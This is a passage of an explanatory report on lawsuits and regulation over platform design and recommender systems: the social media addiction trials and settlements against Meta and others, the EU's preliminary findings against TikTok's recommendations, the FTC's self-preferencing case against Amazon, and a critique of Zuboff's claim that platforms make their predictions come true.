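The verdict is also less informative about recommenders than about the features around them. Section 230, a US law, protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so the jurors were instructed to ignore the content of the posts and videos Kaley had seen. Her lawyers focused on endless feeds, autoplay and notifications. The jury therefore didn't have to decide whether the ranking had selected harmful posts for her.

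Kaley did not have to prove that social media was the sole cause of her problems, only that the companies' negligence was a substantial factor. Meta blamed her turbulent home life and pointed out that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. YouTube argued that it isn't social media and that she had watched its short-video feed for only about a minute a day on average.

The judge refused both companies a new trial in June, and both appealed in July (ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026). Thousands of similar cases are pending, but most of those scheduled next for trial have settled. Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026) reports that the next two teenagers chosen for trial settled or dropped their claims, and that the first school district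 settled with all the companies. A second Los Angeles trial went no further than jury selection. Snap, the owner of Snapchat, settled with both plaintiffs on 2 November, after Meta, TikTok and YouTube had already done so (Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*).

The states' case went to trial in Oakland in August. They accused Meta of using its platforms to "entice, engage and ultimately ensnare" young people (CBS News, *Meta settles social media addiction suit with states for $17 billion*, 2026). Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, testified that the company consistently put profit before safety and focused on how often and how long people used its products. His account of the company's motives is one insider's judgement.

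The trial ended in its second week, when Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle the claims of 47 states. It also agreed to cap young users' daily time, send no push notifications during school hours, and limit "like" counts. Meta presented the agreement as building on its existing efforts to support teenagers.

A settlement leaves the accusations undecided. Meta had said in a court filing that penalties could reach $1.4 trillion, a figure legal experts thought unlikely, if not impossible. The settlement is about 1.2 per cent of that. Even a company that expected to win might pay this much to avoid a small chance of a ruinous loss.

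Two other large awards against Meta in 2026, both in New Mexico, concerned issues other than addictive ranking. A jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in a case about whether it had protected young users from predators and had misled the public about safety. A judge later imposed a $25 billion penalty over statements about privacy and hate speech. Meta has said it will appeal that penalty.

### TikTok and the European Commission

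A provider's intentions matter less under the European Union's Digital Services Act, because a very large platform can break the Act's rules on risk without intending harm. Articles 34 and 35 require these platforms to diligently assess the risks that their design creates and to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them.

The European Commission has issued three sets of preliminary findings against TikTok in 2026. The first, in February, concerned addictive design. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports the Commission's view that endless scrolling "rewards" users with new content and could push them into "autopilot mode". TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to challenge them. Findings on the protection of minors followed in July.

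The third set, published on 6 November, is about the recommender itself. The Commission thinks TikTok failed to assess and reduce the risk of repeatedly recommending similar videos about sadness, isolation or body image (Isola, 2026, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*). Officials believe this is the first enforcement action anywhere to directly challenge a major platform's engagement-based recommendations (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*).

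The Commission describes something like a feedback loop, in which TikTok recommends more of one type of video the more a user interacts with it. But its case doesn't depend on showing that anyone's preferences changed. A system that correctly learns that a lonely teenager watches videos about loneliness, and then supplies them without limit, could cause harm without changing the teenager's tastes.

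The Commission also says that TikTok had identified some of these problems in its own risk assessments. This is evidence that the company knew about them, but the law requires platforms to look for risks, so finding one is part of complying. The Commission accuses TikTok of failing to analyse the risks properly or put suitable safeguards in place. If regulators and courts treated every internal warning as proof of bad intent, companies would have a reason to stop looking for problems.

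None of the three sets of findings is final, and TikTok can still contest the evidence. The maximum fine is 6 per cent of global annual turnover. TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, reportedly hoped for revenue of up to $186 billion in 2025, which would put the maximum at about $11 billion.

### The case against Amazon

In September 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and 17 states sued Amazon for illegally maintaining a monopoly. One accusation was that Amazon biased its search results towards its own products "over ones that Amazon knows are of better quality".

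Amazon responded that the lawsuit was wrong on the facts and the law. In 2024, a judge allowed the FTC's case to proceed, but at that stage a judge assumes the accusations are true and doesn't test them. The Google Shopping case, by contrast, led to a finding against Google that was upheld on appeal.

Outside measurements give the FTC mixed support. In *Measuring Self-Preferencing on Digital Platforms*, Jürgensmeier and Skiera (2024) made more than a million daily observations of how visible products were in unsponsored search results on Amazon's French, German and British sites. They compared the visibility of the same product when Amazon was its default seller and when another company was. Amazon had a significant advantage in only one of eight samples, French bestsellers, where the advantage was 4.9 per cent. Amazon Basics products were 46 to 50 per cent less visible than close substitutes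 from other sellers' own brands.

This may not contradict Farronato and colleagues or Waldfogel, who found that Amazon's brands ranked higher than similar products. They measured a product's position in particular searches, whereas Jürgensmeier and Skiera measured its visibility across the whole site. A battery that comes first in one popular search but is missing from a hundred others could do well on the first measure and badly on the second. The comparison of default sellers also adjusts for sales rank, which could hide some favouritism, just as adjusting for the number of customer ratings could.

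These measurements can't show what Amazon knew. To show that, the FTC would need internal records, such as quality scores for two products and a decision to promote the lower-scoring one. If the software came to favour Amazon's products without anyone deciding it should, as Chen and Tsai think possible, the records may contain no such decision.

### Do platforms make their predictions come true in order to sell them?

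Shoshana Zuboff makes a stronger accusation in *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019). As Shmueli and Tafti summarise it, platforms turn user data into "prediction products" and sell them to advertisers, insurers, political consultants and others in "behavioral futures markets". More accurate predictions are worth more, and platforms can make them more accurate by influencing what users do. Zuboff describes interventions "designed to enhance certainty by doing things", such as choosing when a "buy" button appears on someone's phone, or shutting down a car's engine when an insurance payment is late.

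Shmueli and Tafti point out that these examples don't necessarily involve prediction. A device that stops a car after a missed payment reacts to something that has already happened. Such examples support the claim that companies change behaviour for profit, but Zuboff's argument also depends on companies moving people toward the behaviour they predicted.

Drawing on a confidential company document, The Intercept described in 2018 a Facebook service called "loyalty prediction". The service offered to let advertisers target people by their predicted behaviour, including customers who might be about to switch brands. Facebook responded that it used machine learning to show the right advertisement to the right person, and that it did not claim to know what people think or feel.

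Frank Pasquale, a law professor, worried that such predictions could become "self-fulfilling prophecies", because after making one the company would "have a financial interest in making it true". But he also said that Facebook could satisfy the advertiser by helping to prevent the predicted event. A brand that pays for a list of customers who are likely to leave presumably wants to keep them, and it would lose money if Facebook drove them away to prove its prediction right.

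Zuboff's critics doubt that these companies mainly sell certainty. They think that advertisers buy access to people's attention, and that predictions help the platform decide whose attention to offer. Cory Doctorow argued in *How to Destroy Surveillance Capitalism* (2020) that technology companies exaggerate their powers of persuasion to help sell advertising, and that their monopoly power is the greater problem.

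Whether a platform gains from making its predictions come true depends on how the customer pays. Suppose a platform charges an advertiser $1 a click and predicts that 2 per cent of 10,000 people will click on an advertisement. If 2 per cent click, the platform earns $200. If 3 per cent click, the prediction is wrong but the platform earns $300, so it would gain nothing by holding clicks down to the predicted level.

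A platform has a different incentive when a customer buys the prediction itself, as the insurer does in the predict-then-modify model. Shmueli and Tafti give another example, a health app that buys predictions of which users are at risk of stress. The app's maker wants to reduce their stress, but the platform's predictions would look more accurate if they became stressed. Prediction products do exist outside advertising sales, such as the Google Analytics estimates of how likely a website's visitors are to buy something, or to stop visiting, in the next seven days. Offering these estimates is not evidence that Google tries to change what the visitors do.

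The Meta documents from the Los Angeles trial don't provide that evidence either. They show that the company wanted younger users and more of users' time, whereas a company trying to make its predictions come true would sometimes have to reduce use. If it had predicted that someone would spend 46 minutes on Instagram and that person was on course to spend 60, it would need to send fewer notifications or make the feed duller. A document that supported Zuboff's claim would set a target for prediction error and authorise a team to meet it by changing what users saw.
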